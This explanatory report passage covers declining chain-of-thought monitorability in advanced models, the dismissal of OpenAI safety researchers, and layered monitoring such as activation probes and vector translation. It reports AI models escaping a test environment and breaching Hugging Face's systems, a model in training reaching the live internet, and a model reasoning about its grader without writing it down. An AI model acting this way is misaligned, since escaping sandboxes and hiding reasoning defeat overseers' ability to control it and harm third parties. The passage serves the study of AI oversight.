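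Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter traces. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable. This is a good explanation of the shorter traces, but it is less reassuring about monitoring, because OpenAI had found that shorter traces generally give monitors less information, whatever makes them short.

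*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but argues that it cannot explain all of it, because the drop was bigger than earlier trends would predict and was concentrated in tests where the model's reasoning could count against it. Other changes to training, or another accident with a grader, might have contributed. The essay adds that OpenAI's explanation is the most worrying one, because developers can abandon a harmful technique, but a decline caused by capability alone would continue with every better model.

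A direct comparison of similar models with and without looping would help settle the matter. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to measure this, using monitors that see the chain of thought, the actions or everything. Its score for added influences is the share of flagged cases divided by the smallest share that the influence could have caused, capped at 1. Fu and colleagues showed that this same cap can overstate how much a monitor detects.

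The argument later became tied to a dispute over how OpenAI treated its staff. Around the start of October, the company dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, reports that the three had raised concerns about keeping models legible and about a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

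Korbak and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had objected to their communication with outside safety organisations. Korbak said that talking to one of them, METR, was part of the job, and Balesni denied sharing confidential information. Wang was told that the reason for the dismissal was access to an executive's email. Wang said OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when asked. OpenAI rejected the researchers' account, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

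Neither side's account settles the technical question. In September, Korbak had publicly agreed with OpenAI that the decline came from a jump in intelligence and not from the architecture, but called the trend deeply worrying. Korbak is also listed as an author of the November study, for work done while at the company. Outsiders can't check such claims themselves, so several people on both sides of the argument called for independent audits.

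### What could supplement traces

One option is to get more information from the reasoning that models still write. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies improved detection. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer about a stronger model's behaviour also helped. Kaplan expects that developers can track specific kinds of misconduct by making separate monitoring models more capable as the models they watch improve.

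Monitors can also use signals other than the reasoning text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that include isolated training environments and monitoring of most internal and external uses of its frontier models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring's first alerts come from activation probes, which look for known patterns in a model's internal vectors. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full record to decide whether a person should intervene.

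OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company had designed the safeguards with that incident in mind, so the replay is an easy test. Better evidence comes from a new case in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

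A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to recognise. It might show that a model's state resembles deception, but not what the deception is about. Anthropic has worked on tools that translate internal activity into text, which could in principle describe a plan that no one thought to look for. Such tools revealed the episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about its grader without writing any of it down.

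Reading internal vectors is part of a field that Astral Codex Ten describes as still in its infancy, so a developer could not safely rely on such translations alone. A fluent translation of a vector may be incomplete or wrong, a concern researchers have also raised about chains of thought since 2022. Decoding CODI's vectors into likely words, for example, did not recover everything the model used. Researchers can test a translation by changing the model's internal state, much as they test written steps by changing them. If, according to the translation, the model is relying on the number 6, changing that part of the internal state to represent 7 should change the answer accordingly.

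Pachocki does not expect such methods to be ready in time without a deliberate delay. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can directly teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan would instead combine safeguards, including direct tests of whether models can avoid monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.
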